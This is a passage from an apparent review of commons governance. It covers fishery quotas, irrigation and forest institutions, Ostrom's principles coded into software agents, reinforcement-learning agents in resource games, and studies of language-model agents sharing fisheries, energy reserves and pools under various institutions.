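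Conflict with outsiders can also turn violent. On Chilika Lake in the Indian state of Orissa, outsiders began to compete with the traditional fishing communities for the catch in the 1990s. There was no effective way to settle the dispute, and in 1999 four community members were shot. By contrast, the farmers of Kottapalle, also in India, used their organisation to deal with outsiders. In dry periods they collected money to lobby officials for more water, and their employees made sure villages upstream did not block the flow. Lobbying does not create more water, however, so some of Kottapalle's gain may have come at other villages' expense.

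### Quotas, contractors and parks

Users who cannot organise may do better with a different arrangement. For fisheries, the main market alternative is the individual transferable quota. A government limits the year's total catch and divides it into shares, which the holders can sell. In the token game, a government could issue 36 permits and let the players trade them. Each token in the resource would earn a surplus of 9 cents, so a player who wanted to add another would have to pay about 9 cents for a permit and would gain nothing. The total surplus would be 324 cents, the most the group can get.

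Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham (2008) compared more than 11,000 fisheries, of which 121 had adopted such quotas by 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch had fallen below a tenth of its past maximum. By 2003, fisheries with quotas were about half as likely to have collapsed as those without. Governments may have introduced quotas mainly in fisheries that were already in better shape, although the researchers tried to allow for this by comparing similar ones. The limit on the total catch, rather than the individual shares, may also explain much of the difference. Anna Birkenbach, David Kaczan and Martin Smith (2017) found that individual shares had another benefit in 39 American fisheries, where they slowed the race to catch fish before the season closed.

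Quotas need officials who can estimate the stock and check what boats bring ashore. That is feasible for large vessels that use a few ports, but much harder for canoes landing on hundreds of beaches. If the government gives the 36 permits away, the first holders receive the 324 cents, and newcomers have to buy permits. The objection that self-governing villages exclude people therefore applies to quotas too.

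Canals can also be managed privately. In northern China, water user associations run some irrigation systems and private contractors run others. *Empirical assessment of water management institutions in northern China* finds that the associations did better than ordinary collective management on maintenance spending, timely water delivery and fee collection. Contractors also did better than collective management, but by less.

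Many governments have tried to share the management of large canals with farmers. Merrey argues that they have mostly handed over the expense and hard work while keeping the power, so farmers still have no remedy if the agency fails to deliver their water. In his view, an agency is more likely to serve farmers well if it depends on their fees and runs only one system. This would correct the faulty incentive that Tang and Ostrom saw at Gondalpur without requiring farmers to run the whole system.

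Comparisons involving protected areas can easily mislead in the other direction. Hayes found no difference in density between protected forests and others, but governments often put parks on steep or remote land that few people would clear anyway. Kwaw Andam and colleagues (2008) compared protected land in Costa Rica with similar unprotected land. They estimated that state protection had prevented the loss of about 10 per cent of the protected forest. Simpler methods that ignored the parks' locations overstated this benefit by more than 65 per cent.

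Governments can also act across a whole district. In the Brazilian municipality of Paragominas, forest loss fell after a programme of monitoring and support for better land use, but the fall was statistically significant in only one of the next five years.

State power and self-government can reinforce each other. The West Basin settlement combined the users' own rules, tradable pumping shares and a court. Kathryn Baragwanath and Ella Bayi (2020) compared land just inside and just outside the borders of Indigenous territories in the Brazilian Amazon. Deforestation was significantly lower inside the borders only where the government had granted full collective property rights. Residents with those rights could call on the state to remove intruders, which the Mexican fishers had been unable to do.

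## Can such institutions be programmed into software agents, or learned by them?

Programmers can turn most of Ostrom's principles into rules that software agents follow, and in simulations those rules have kept the agents from exhausting shared resources. Agents that learn by trial and error can also come to restrain one another, though they sometimes settle on a rule that suits none of them. In nearly all of this work, the researchers built the willingness to enforce rules into the agents, so we can learn little from it about how self-interested users would acquire that willingness.

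### Networks without an owner

Sensors in a field may pass on one another's messages, which uses up their batteries. Households with solar panels both supply electricity to a local grid and draw it from the grid. Computers that belong to different organisations may share processing time. These are examples of what engineers call open systems, in which devices with different owners depend on one limited resource and can join or leave at any time.

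*Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions* (Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, 2012) explains why the usual remedies don't suit open systems. If one owner takes over the resource, the system is no longer open, and if a central computer makes all the decisions, the system is no longer distributed. The decisions are also too fast and frequent for a human operator. Some members will take too much, either because of a fault or on purpose, and the others can't be relied on to correct this. An engineer may therefore prefer an allocation scheme that wastes a little but keeps working when members break the rules over one that is ideal only if everyone follows them.

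Several of Ostrom's principles also resemble techniques that computer scientists already had. The lecture slides *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems* (Pitt and Mertzani, 2024) match user boundaries to access control, collective choice to voting procedures, and conflict resolution to automated methods for settling disputes.

### Six principles as rules a program can run

In the resource game that Pitt and his co-authors designed, a pool refills from outside, like a reservoir. Each round, members ask for some of the resource, one agent, the head, allocates shares, and members then take what they want, which may be more than their share. The head also runs the members' votes, imposes penalties, and appoints a gatekeeper, who admits and expels members, and a monitor, who checks the pool and what members take from it.

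The rules keep four ideas apart:

- **Physical ability.** Any agent can take from the pool, including an outsider.
- **Power.** Some actions count only if the right agent performs them. An outsider can send a request, but it has no effect, like a ballot paper from someone who is not on the register.
- **Permission.** In one version of the rules, the gatekeeper has the power to expel any member, but has permission to do so only after that member's penalties reach a set level. An expulsion without permission would take effect and would also be a breach.
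- **Obligation.** The head must grant valid requests and declare the result of a vote as the members cast it.

Pitt and colleagues wrote the rules in the Event Calculus, a logic in which events start and end facts. If the gatekeeper admits an agent at time 5, its membership holds from then until some later event ends it. Given a list of events, a program can work out who has which powers at any moment. Graduated sanctions and appeals look roughly like this, with the penalties from the simulations:

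```
when the monitor reports that A took more than its share:
    add 1 to A's offences
    the head may now sanction A at level = A's offences

when the head sanctions A at level L:
    if L is 1, 2 or 3:  A cannot request anything for 5 × L rounds
    if L is above 3:    the gatekeeper may expel A

when A appeals:
    if nobody reported A in the previous 30 rounds:
        cancel the sanction and subtract 1 from A's offences
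```

An agent that takes 60 units when it was allocated 50 sits out five rounds the first time and loses its membership the fourth time. The appeal protects members who break a rule by accident, on the assumption that deliberate cheats will have broken rules recently.

The researchers treated Ostrom's first six principles in this way. The seventh, recognition by the government, held automatically because the simulations contained no government. They left the eighth, nested institutions, for later. Pitt and Mertzani use rice farming on Bali to show why nesting matters. Groups of farmers who share a river need to plant at different times, because there is not enough water for everybody at once. They also need to leave their fields fallow at the same time to starve pests. Water temples coordinate the planting at a level between the single group and the whole catchment, and rice yields are highest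 at that level.

### How long the programmed institutions lasted

Each simulation begins with 100 members, 20 outsiders and a full pool of 10,000 units. Each member asks for an average of 50 units in nine rounds out of ten, so together they ask for about 4,500 a round. The inflow changes every 50 rounds. In bad periods it is 3,500 or less, and a full pool would be empty within ten rounds if everyone got what they asked for.

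The members can survive a bad period by changing how they share the pool. Under a queue, members at the front get everything they ask for until the pool runs out, while under rationing nobody gets more than an equal share. Members vote for the queue when the pool is more than about three quarters full, and for rationing otherwise.

Pitt and colleagues ran each combination of principles 100 times, for up to 500 rounds. Half of the outsiders were willing to steal. The last column compares what the agents took over an institution's lifetime with the theoretical maximum.

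| Members | Principles in force | What happened to the institutions | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | Boundaries | All failed at around round 140 | 30% |
| All honest | + fit with local conditions | A fifth lasted more than twice as long | 39% |
| All honest | + collective choice | All lasted 500 rounds | Over 99% |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | The same three | Four fifths failed before round 140, the rest soon after 300 | 38% |
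| Half cheat, some make mistakes | + monitoring | Very few failed, but they expelled far more than 50 members | 50% |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | + graduated sanctions | None failed | 77% |
| Half cheat, some make mistakes | + conflict resolution | Very few failed | 79% |

Institutions with monitoring but no graduated sanctions expelled agents after one offence, so they lost many that had only made a mistake. Graduated sanctions kept most of these agents in and gave cheats a chance to reform. Appeals kept even more members but sometimes let off a deliberate cheat, so a few pools were depleted.

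Monitoring can also ruin an institution. Checking one member uses 50 units, as much as an average request, so checking a tenth of the members uses about 500 units a round. When all the members were honest, checking that many emptied every pool before round 150, while checking one in a hundred left nearly all the pools intact. But when half the members cheated, almost 95 per cent of the pools were empty before round 175 if one member in a hundred was checked, compared with 30 per cent if a tenth were. Farmers at Valencia and fishers at Alanya avoided this problem because they could watch one another while they worked.

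The results of Pitt and colleagues do not fully support their conclusion that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting electronic institutions. Honest members did best with only the first three principles, so the others are not always necessary. The researchers also added the principles in a fixed order, so they never tested, say, graduated sanctions without voting. The large gain from collective choice may be due entirely to how often decisions were made. Members voted every round, whereas the outside authority that replaced them used the same reasoning but reconsidered only once every 50 rounds.

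The officers are also unrealistically honest, since the monitor never misreports and the head never takes a bribe. Powers and colleagues point out that such models assume somebody will do these jobs faithfully, so they worked out when monitoring is worthwhile. Still, the simulations show that Ostrom's principles can be made precise enough for a program to follow, and they let an engineer see the burden a rule imposes before anyone relies on it.

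Members in these simulations choose between methods written by a programmer. *Managing the commons* (Ghorbani and Bravo, 2016) lets simulated users make the rule themselves. Each user has a habit such as "take 5 units when my energy is below zero" or "take 10 units every 20 steps". Users who are doing badly copy a successful neighbour or try something new. At regular meetings, if enough users are dissatisfied, the most common habit becomes a rule for everybody. These shared rules made the resource more sustainable, although the users had no foresight and did not bargain. But the model leaves out the problems of commitment and monitoring, because nobody in it can break a rule.

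### Agents that learn to overharvest

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that brought higher rewards. The programmer does not give it a rule about sharing. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) at the AI laboratory DeepMind used this method to study a commons in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*.

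The agents move around a grid and collect apples. An apple is more likely to grow back if others are left nearby. The chance per step is 10 per cent with more than four apples nearby, 1 per cent with one or two, and zero with none, so if the agents strip a patch, it stays bare until the game restarts. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps. Firing earns nothing directly and takes time away from collecting.

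An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. A group went through three phases:

1. **Naivety.** For about 900 games, the agents wandered around and picked whatever they came across. Apples stayed plentiful.
2. **Tragedy.** The agents became skilled at finding apples and stripped the grid about halfway through each game. At the worst point they collected less than half as many as when they had moved at random.
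3. **Maturity.** From about game 1,500, the agents learned to shoot competitors. With fewer agents harvesting at any one time, the apples recovered, and the total harvest eventually rose slightly above its original level.

When the researchers disabled the beam, harvesting remained much less sustainable. But this recovery involves no institution. The agents shoot whoever is in the way, including an agent that has been leaving apples to grow, rather than punishing greed. Their behavior is more like the fights over fishing sites at Alanya than the lottery that ended them.

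The beam also lets agents claim territory. When only one agent in twelve could fire it, that agent guarded a small area, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others, who depleted the rest of the map. When all twelve could fire, harvests were more unequal on maps whose walls made an area easy to defend. On one map with an especially rich corner, the first agent to learn how to keep others out stayed ahead permanently.

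Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, changed what the agents were trying to achieve in a version of the same game. A computer compared pairs of finished games and picked the one that scored better on a measure such as sustainability or equality. A neural network learned from these comparisons to predict which actions lead to good outcomes for the group, and the agents trained on its predictions instead of on how many apples they each collected. They learned to hold back when apples were scarce. This works in the one game the researchers tried, but it removes the dilemma by changing the agents' aims, and devices with different owners will not all accept a reward chosen by somebody else.

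### Learning whom to punish

Shooting can become a sanction only if agents agree on what deserves it. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) studied agents that forage for berries, some of which are poisonous. The poison acts after a delay, so agents have trouble connecting the harm with the berry. A taboo on eating the poisonous berries helps because the punishment is immediate. When the researchers added a second taboo, on a harmless berry, the agents learned to punish and comply faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of training. A later paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, suggests that pointless rules help agents learn how to enforce and follow rules in general.

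The next step was to let the group work out its own taboos. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), all agents can see a public record of who punished whom and in what circumstances. From this record, each agent learns to predict what the group would punish. It earns a small bonus for punishing such behaviour and loses twice as much for punishing anything else.

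In one of their games, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster that colour grows, so the group does best by planting mostly one colour. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green, and all of them would rather eat than plant. Groups with the new design were more likely to agree on a colour, and they earned more even after subtracting what they lost through punishment. They punished no less than other groups, but more of their punishments went to agents that planted the wrong colour or none.

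Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If a few agents happen to plant blue early and punish those that don't plant, the others learn to approve of blue, and planting anything else soon becomes risky. An agent that follows the group's past punishments cannot judge whether the rule is good.

Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen did better than agents without the design, but not as well as those with the full public record. The benefit of the full public record fits Vanderschraaf's finding that private gossip does little to deter cheats. The researchers also had to fix the agents' idea of a breach after a set period. Otherwise earnings rose quickly and then fell, possibly because once everyone obeys a rule, the agents see no more breaches and lose the ability to recognise one.

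The programmer solves the problem of second-order free riding by giving agents a bonus for punishing with the group. Human users have no programmer to give them such a bonus. Punishment also affects cooperation in newer systems. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a language model trained on rewards for the whole group. Its contributions to a common fund fell from 81 to 31 per cent between two stages of training when players could not punish one another, but stayed above 90 per cent when they could.

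### A learned manager for human groups

In the studies so far, software agents shared a resource with one another. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a program to allocate a resource among people. (Koster is the Köster of the berry experiments.)

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. Each round, a manager hands units to the players, who decide how many to keep and how many to return. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, and the pool cannot hold more than 200. If each player receives 50, returns 36 and keeps 14, the pool stays full. If one player instead keeps all 50, that player gains an extra 36 units that round, but the pool falls to about 150, so everyone has less to share in the next round.

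An equal split encourages free riding, because free riders get as much as everyone else. The manager could instead hand out units in proportion to what each player returned in the previous round. But a player who returns nothing then receives nothing, has nothing to return, and is permanently excluded, so the rule works like a grim trigger that punishes only that player.

To find something better, the researchers recorded several hundred games and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then trained the manager on these imitations, rewarding it for the total that the players kept over the whole game. Finally, they tested it with new people, using 40 groups for each of four allocation rules. The table reports inequality as the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and approaches 1 as one person earns everything.

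| Allocation rule | Games that lasted 40 rounds | Those games with all four players still active | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All | About 0.1 |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% | All | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | None | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned | 65% | More than half | Just over 0.2 |

Players under the learned manager earned about 150 per cent more in total than those under the proportional rule, the best of the other three. Inequality was low under the first two rules because most of those groups exhausted the pool and everyone earned little.

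The learned manager shared widely when the pool was full and became stricter when it was low. When players returned nothing, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. This resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions in one respect, since a short penalty lets the offender contribute again. The program learned this by maximising earnings, without being told to be lenient.

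Koster and colleagues then condensed this behaviour into a formula. If the pool holds R units, the manager splits a fraction (R/200)²² of it equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. The equal part is the whole pool at 200 units, about 32 per cent at 190 and only 10 per cent at 180. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this formula as under the learned manager, with less inequality. They later earned somewhat more under a retrained manager than under the formula, but again less equally.

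Players clearly preferred the formula to the learned manager. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and would rather play with it again. Some of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the formula worked but told players only that the learned manager aimed to make them as much money as possible.

This is good evidence that a program can find a workable allocation rule for people, at least for online players in Britain and the United States in a simple game. But the players did not govern themselves, because they could not talk, vote, punish one another or replace the manager. The researchers chose the manager's goal, and monitoring was perfect and took no effort. Players also could not take from the pool themselves, as fishers can, because the manager decided what each of them received. Of Ostrom's principles, the game has clear boundaries, monitoring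 and a form of temporary exclusion, but no collective choice.

*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the idea to many overlapping pools, though only with simulated users. Equal sharing drove cooperation almost to zero, and proportional sharing kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of 0.65. A learned manager achieved nearly full cooperation on one type of network, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Oin, Zou and Wang too reduced the manager to a simpler rule, which protects users with few connections from running out, rewards contributions by those with a moderate number, and redistributes from those with the most.

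### Written rules and learned norms

Written rules have the advantage that people can read them before they take effect. The owner of a solar panel could check how many offences lead to expulsion and whether there is an appeal. But whoever writes the rules has to foresee the circumstances. In the simulations by Pitt and colleagues, the same rate of monitoring that saved many of the dishonest groups ruined the honest ones, and no one can tell from the rules which kind of group will use them.

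One solution is to let the members change the rules, but unlimited change creates new problems. Pitt and Mertzani cite the philosopher Peter Suber's thesis that a system of rules with unrestricted power to amend itself will end in paradox. They give a short program that returns "true" or "false" for the same query depending on which of two rules it tries first, because trying one deletes a fact the other needs. The users Ostrom studied limit this danger by making the deeper rules harder to change, and Pitt and colleagues do something similar by keeping the head's position fixed.

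Learned norms require less foresight from designers, but they can be as arbitrary as the norm about blue berries or as unequal as the guarded territories. They may also adapt less than hoped, since Vinitsky and colleagues had to freeze their agents' idea of a breach to keep it stable. Learned norms also can't be read directly, so Koster's team had to give their manager false information about the pool's size to find out how it reacted.

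The two methods can be combined. A program can search for a good rule in simulation, and people can then write down a simple version and inspect it, as Koster's and Oin's teams did. Agents built on language models can combine the methods in another way, because they can state a norm in ordinary words. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), such agents propose norms, vote on them and learn from the results. A human group could also vote on Koster's formula, or replace its exponent of 22 with a smaller one to share more equally when the pool is not quite full. Koster's players did not vote on the rule, so the experiment does not show whether people would choose it themselves and keep to it without a computer enforcing it.

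## Do language-model agents exhaust shared resources, and which institutions help them?

Groups of language-model agents often exhaust a shared resource, especially when it is scarce, the group is large, or one member has power over the rest. Talking and voting on a common limit have helped them, mostly when there was enough for everyone. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and exchanges messages over many steps. Unlike DeepMind's apple-picking agents, which had to learn everything by trial and error, language models are trained on text that discusses fisheries, fairness and Garrett Hardin, which makes their behaviour in these games harder to interpret.

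### Five agents and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, the test that several later studies adapt. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has three steps:

1. Every agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. All five catches become public, and the agents discuss them in ordinary language.
3. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery is finished.

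Catches of 10 tons each can go on forever, as in the earlier example of five users and a stock of 100, but catches of 20 each empty the lake in the first month, before anyone has spoken. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic, one with sheep on a pasture and one with factories that pollute a river.

The instructions explained the rules without encouraging greed or cooperation. In each run, a single model played all five agents. Each model had 15 runs, five in each version.

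| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

These results are for 2024 models, and much of the failure seems to come from bad arithmetic rather than greed. When the researchers asked each model on its own how much to take, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30 per cent of the time. Models that did better on this question also kept the resource going for longer. Hardin's herdsman foresees the damage and adds a cow anyway. If an agent instead takes 20 tons because it has not worked out what happens when five agents do so, a fine may not be the best remedy.

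Discussion helped the agents avoid overuse, as it does among people. Without it, overuse rose by a little over 20 per cent among the four models that had survived most often. In most conversations, the agents had settled on a limit at or below the sustainable one. More than half of what they wrote was negotiation, and only about 1 per cent was excuses or punishment.

The agreements were fragile. In another test, four copies of GPT-4o fished together for three months before a fifth agent joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no knowledge of the earlier months. The share of runs that lasted a year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch in the fourth month and the others then persuaded it to take less. They could only use persuasion because they had no way to expel the newcomer or take back its fish.

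### "What if everyone did that?"

Piatti and colleagues also tried to improve the agents' reasoning with an idea from moral philosophy, that people often judge an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups with this warning lasted four months longer on average.

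But the sentence included the amount, which the agents had been miscalculating, as well as a reason to care about it, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the moral idea. A fairer test would have the agents imagine everyone doing the same and calculate the amount themselves.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery version with three runs per model. The fishery lasted the full 12 months in every run with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, a newer model whose weights anyone can download. GPT-4-turbo's agents caught 120 tons each, the most that a lasting fishery can yield. The 53 per cent in the original study was an average over three versions, and GPT-4o had done worse with the pasture and the river than with the lake. So the reproduction confirms which models succeed at fishing, but it doesn't show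 that they manage shared resources well in general.

The warning sentence again had a large effect. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, made the largest possible sustainable catch with the warning but emptied the lake in the first month without it. With two older models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the fishery collapsed after a month either way.

Curvo and colleagues then put different models in the same group. When all the agents run GPT-4o-mini, each takes 20 tons in the first month. The middle column of the table shows how many fish would be left for the second month if each GPT-4o-mini agent also took 20 tons in a mixed group and each DeepSeek-V3 agent took 10.

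| Group | Fish in month 2 (tons) | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 12 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 12 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 6.3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 40 | 1.0 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 1.3 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 1.0 |

After the first harvest, the DeepSeek agents proposed a limit of 10 tons each, and a lone GPT-4o-mini agreed to it. With two or more heavy users such as GPT-4o-mini, the agreement usually came too late to save the stock. Persuasion did not always work even with only one heavy user. A group of four copies of GPT-4-turbo and one of GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months.

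In another version, rubbish piles up in a shared house and the agents have to clear it. Curvo and colleagues describe the mathematics as equivalent to the fishery's, but the results were oddly different. They tested eight of the nine models that had exhausted the lake in every run, and five of these kept the house habitable for 12 months every time. The agents also discussed taking turns, which they never did when fishing. Curvo and colleagues suggest loss aversion, a tendency to try harder to avoid losses than to make gains. A simpler possibility is that the training text contains many household rotas. Either way, a model may do much better or worse in a different story than it did in the fishery.

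### Households that drained their own reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a resource that is harder to manage than the GovSim lake, where the fish come back quickly and the sustainable catch is a round number. Four agents play households that have spare electricity by day but are each 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short at night, so together they need 11 kWh a night from a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and refills fastest when it is half full.

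The agents could reduce their demand or put some of their daytime surplus into the reserve. They could not talk to each other, see what the others took, or know when the run would end. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. Its prompt also included a warning that heavy use could reduce what the whole group had later, but no request to protect the reserve.

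The researchers changed only how fast the reserve refilled and ran each combination ten times, with 24 rounds per run. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, as a share of the half-full level.

| Fastest possible refill per round (the group needs 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 kWh | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 kWh | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
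| 10 kWh | 13% | 24% | 36% |
| 9.17 kWh | 39% | 46% | 58% |

All three models preserved the reserve when it refilled fast enough to meet their full demand, and ran it down as soon as it did not. At the slowest refill rate, the reserve was nearly empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs. The households then had to buy expensive grid power for much of the second half of the run.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues checked whether the households could have avoided draining the reserve, which GovSim's scores alone would not show under scarcity. They calculated a plan that gives all four households the best service over time, counting each round as worth 95 per cent of the one before. Under that plan the reserve never falls below half. It also stayed above half when they assumed that each household cared only about its own service and kept the 95 per cent weighting. Selfish households drained the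 reserve only when they gave later rounds less weight, and at 90 per cent they drained it about as much as Grok did.

This discount is the same quantity as δ in the grim trigger. The agents therefore behave like selfish users who are too impatient. The researchers rightly do not claim that the models contain such a number, because an agent that misunderstood how the reserve refills would behave the same way. The calculations also used the exact equations, while the agents saw only the reserve's current state and the expected inflow.

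If poor planning were the only problem, more reasoning should help. When the researchers let the models reason for longer at the slowest refill rate, Gemini's shortfall fell from 46 to 10 per cent. GPT's and Grok's shortfalls rose slightly, but those increases could easily be due to chance.

### Groups of 64 and 256

Groups of four or five agents are much smaller than the groups that shared Ostrom's canals. Asking a model for a decision in every round becomes expensive with hundreds of agents, so *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had each model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a short program that played all 20 rounds. The researchers told the models to be public-spirited for half of the strategies and selfish for the other half. They collected 9,216 strategies for three games from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini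 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

In the commons game, each player takes either a modest share of the stock or twice as much. A full stock recovers completely if everyone takes the modest share, but if everyone takes double in the first round, nothing is left to grow back. Scores run from 0 per cent for the worst possible total to 100 per cent for the best.

Public-spirited strategies by Claude and GPT did well together at every group size up to 256. Gemini's did well in groups of four, but scored only about 50 per cent in groups of 64, even with no selfish strategies among them. A developer who tested Gemini only in small groups would have missed this drop.

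Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who each choose a model and an attitude, and tend to copy others who earn more. With groups of four, the population settled at 91 per cent of the scale, and 56 per cent of users kept the public-spirited instruction. With groups of 64, the population settled at 15 per cent, and 19 per cent of users kept that instruction.

The likely reason is that small groups differ more from one another. If half the users are public-spirited, about one in sixteen random groups of four will consist entirely of such users, and its members will earn enough for others to want to copy them. A random group of 64 would practically never lack selfish members, so the selfish members of each group look like the ones to imitate. The players were also anonymous and could not talk. They saw only how many had held back in the last round, so they could not build reputations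 or scold one another. The study is best read as a warning about large groups without institutions.

### A norm by imitation or by vote

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* tests two ways agents might arrive at a common rule. They can see how well some of the others are doing and imitate them, or they can propose limits in plain words and vote. Unlike GovSim's agents, they don't know the formula linking their effort to the later state of the stock, so they have to infer it from results. A run lasts 50 rounds unless the stock collapses or an agent starves first.

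Across three models, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, groups lasted an average of 16 rounds with neither imitation nor voting, 18 with imitation alone and 27 with voting alone. Voting alone did best, at 38 rounds, when the agents started with selfish maxims such as taking as much as possible while fish are abundant. It sometimes did better than voting and imitation together. This makes sense because the fisher who takes the most is the most successful in the short run, so a newcomer to the problem who copies success will learn to take more.

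Agents could also be too restrained. When the stock grew fast, groups of smaller models that started out altruistic sometimes caught so little that a member starved. DeepSeek-R1 kept adjusting its limits and often reached round 50, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to settle on a cautious limit and last about 30 rounds. A norm that everyone obeys can still fail if the group can't tell that its catch limit is wrong.

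The agents could also pay to fine one another. But the researchers tested removing the fines only on simpler programs with fixed rules, which used up the stock faster without fines. So we can't tell from this study whether fines helped the language models.

### Leaders with and without power

A group with a leader might not need to reach agreement. In April 2026, Faulkner and colleagues published a version of the GovSim fishery with elections. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, explains that the elected leader steers the agenda and the discussion, but each agent still decides its own catch.

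Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, studied unelected leaders who have power, using a game adapted from a laboratory experiment by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four agents share a pool of $120. After each of 12 rounds, whatever remains in the pool doubles, up to a maximum of $120. An agent that takes $3 from the pool earns $1, and each agent's equal share of what remains falls by 75 cents, so the taker gains 25 cents overall and the other three lose 75 cents each.

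Borah compared four arrangements. The counts below cover the six models with full results in the main comparison, at five runs each.

| Arrangement | Runs that lasted 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equals choose at the same time | 27 of 30 |
| A "boss" chooses last, with the same limit as the others | 14 of 30 |
| A "king" chooses last and may take everything that is left | 7 of 30 |
| A king who may also lie about the size of the pool | 4 of 30 |

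The boss has no larger limit than anyone else, but letting it move last and see what the others took was enough to halve the number of runs in which the pool survived. GPT-5 kept the pool going in every run under a boss and in none under a king, while GPT-4o kept it going in every run under either. In an average round, GPT-4o-mini as king took 96 per cent of what it found in the pool.

Across eleven models, pools did not last as long where the king took a larger share, partly because taking most of a pool ends it. The more useful finding is that equality prevented collapse for nearly all of these models. Once a king could undo the subjects' restraint, they had no way to recover, because they could not limit the king, replace it or refuse to play. In Ostrom's terms, the king has full rights of withdrawal and is accountable to nobody.

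However, a group can survive in this game and still earn much less than it could. The group would earn the most, $1,440, if nobody ever took anything, because money left in the pool pays better than money taken out. The group of equal GPT-5 agents earned about $925. They took roughly half the pool each round, which would be the right policy for a fishery, and received the maximum score on Borah's measure of efficiency for doing so.

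### Agents that write their own laws

In all these experiments, the researcher decided which institutions the agents could have, but Rehm let the agents write their own. Five agents share a lake that works like GovSim's, except that each needs 7 tons of fish a round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and if it has none left, it starves and leaves the game for good.

After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose a law written as a short computer program. A law can limit catches, set penalties, move fish between members and a common treasury, or expel a member. A checker runs each proposal on a copy of the game and sends faulty laws back for repair. The agents see a one-sentence summary of the law and a preview of its immediate effects, then vote. A law that wins a majority runs automatically in every later round until the agents repeal it.

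Rehm tested three lakes:

- The ample lake always holds up to 100 tons, so it can yield 50 a round, and the five agents need 35.
- The tight lake shrinks to 65 tons. Everybody can survive the 12 rounds, but only by saving fish from the early rounds.
- The poor lake shrinks to 56 tons and then yields only 28 a round, enough for four agents.

Eight models from four companies each played every version five times, with the same model in every seat. The table shows how many runs lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. An expelled agent does not count as starved.

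| Lake | Arrangement | Successful runs | Average members left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample | No laws | 21 of 40 | 3.1 |
| Ample | Own laws, by majority | 30 of 40 | 4.0 |
| Tight | No laws | 2 of 40 | 0.5 |
| Tight | Own laws, by majority | 2 of 40 | 0.6 |
| Poor | No laws | 0 of 40 | 0.5 |
| Poor | Own laws, by majority | 1 of 40 | 0.5 |
| Poor | Own laws, with longer reasoning | 11 of 40 | 0.8 |
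| Poor | One agent makes the laws | 6 of 40 | 0.5 |
| Poor | Own laws, with 100 tons in the treasury | 11 of 40 | 1.4 |

On the ample lake, self-government raised the success rate from 52.5 to 75 per cent. Rehm matched each run with laws to one without. The results differed in 15 pairs, and the run with laws did better in 12 of them. If laws made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time. But Rehm made six such comparisons, which increases the likelihood that at least one would look striking by chance. A standard correction for this raises the figure to 21 per cent, so the improvement is plausible but not established.

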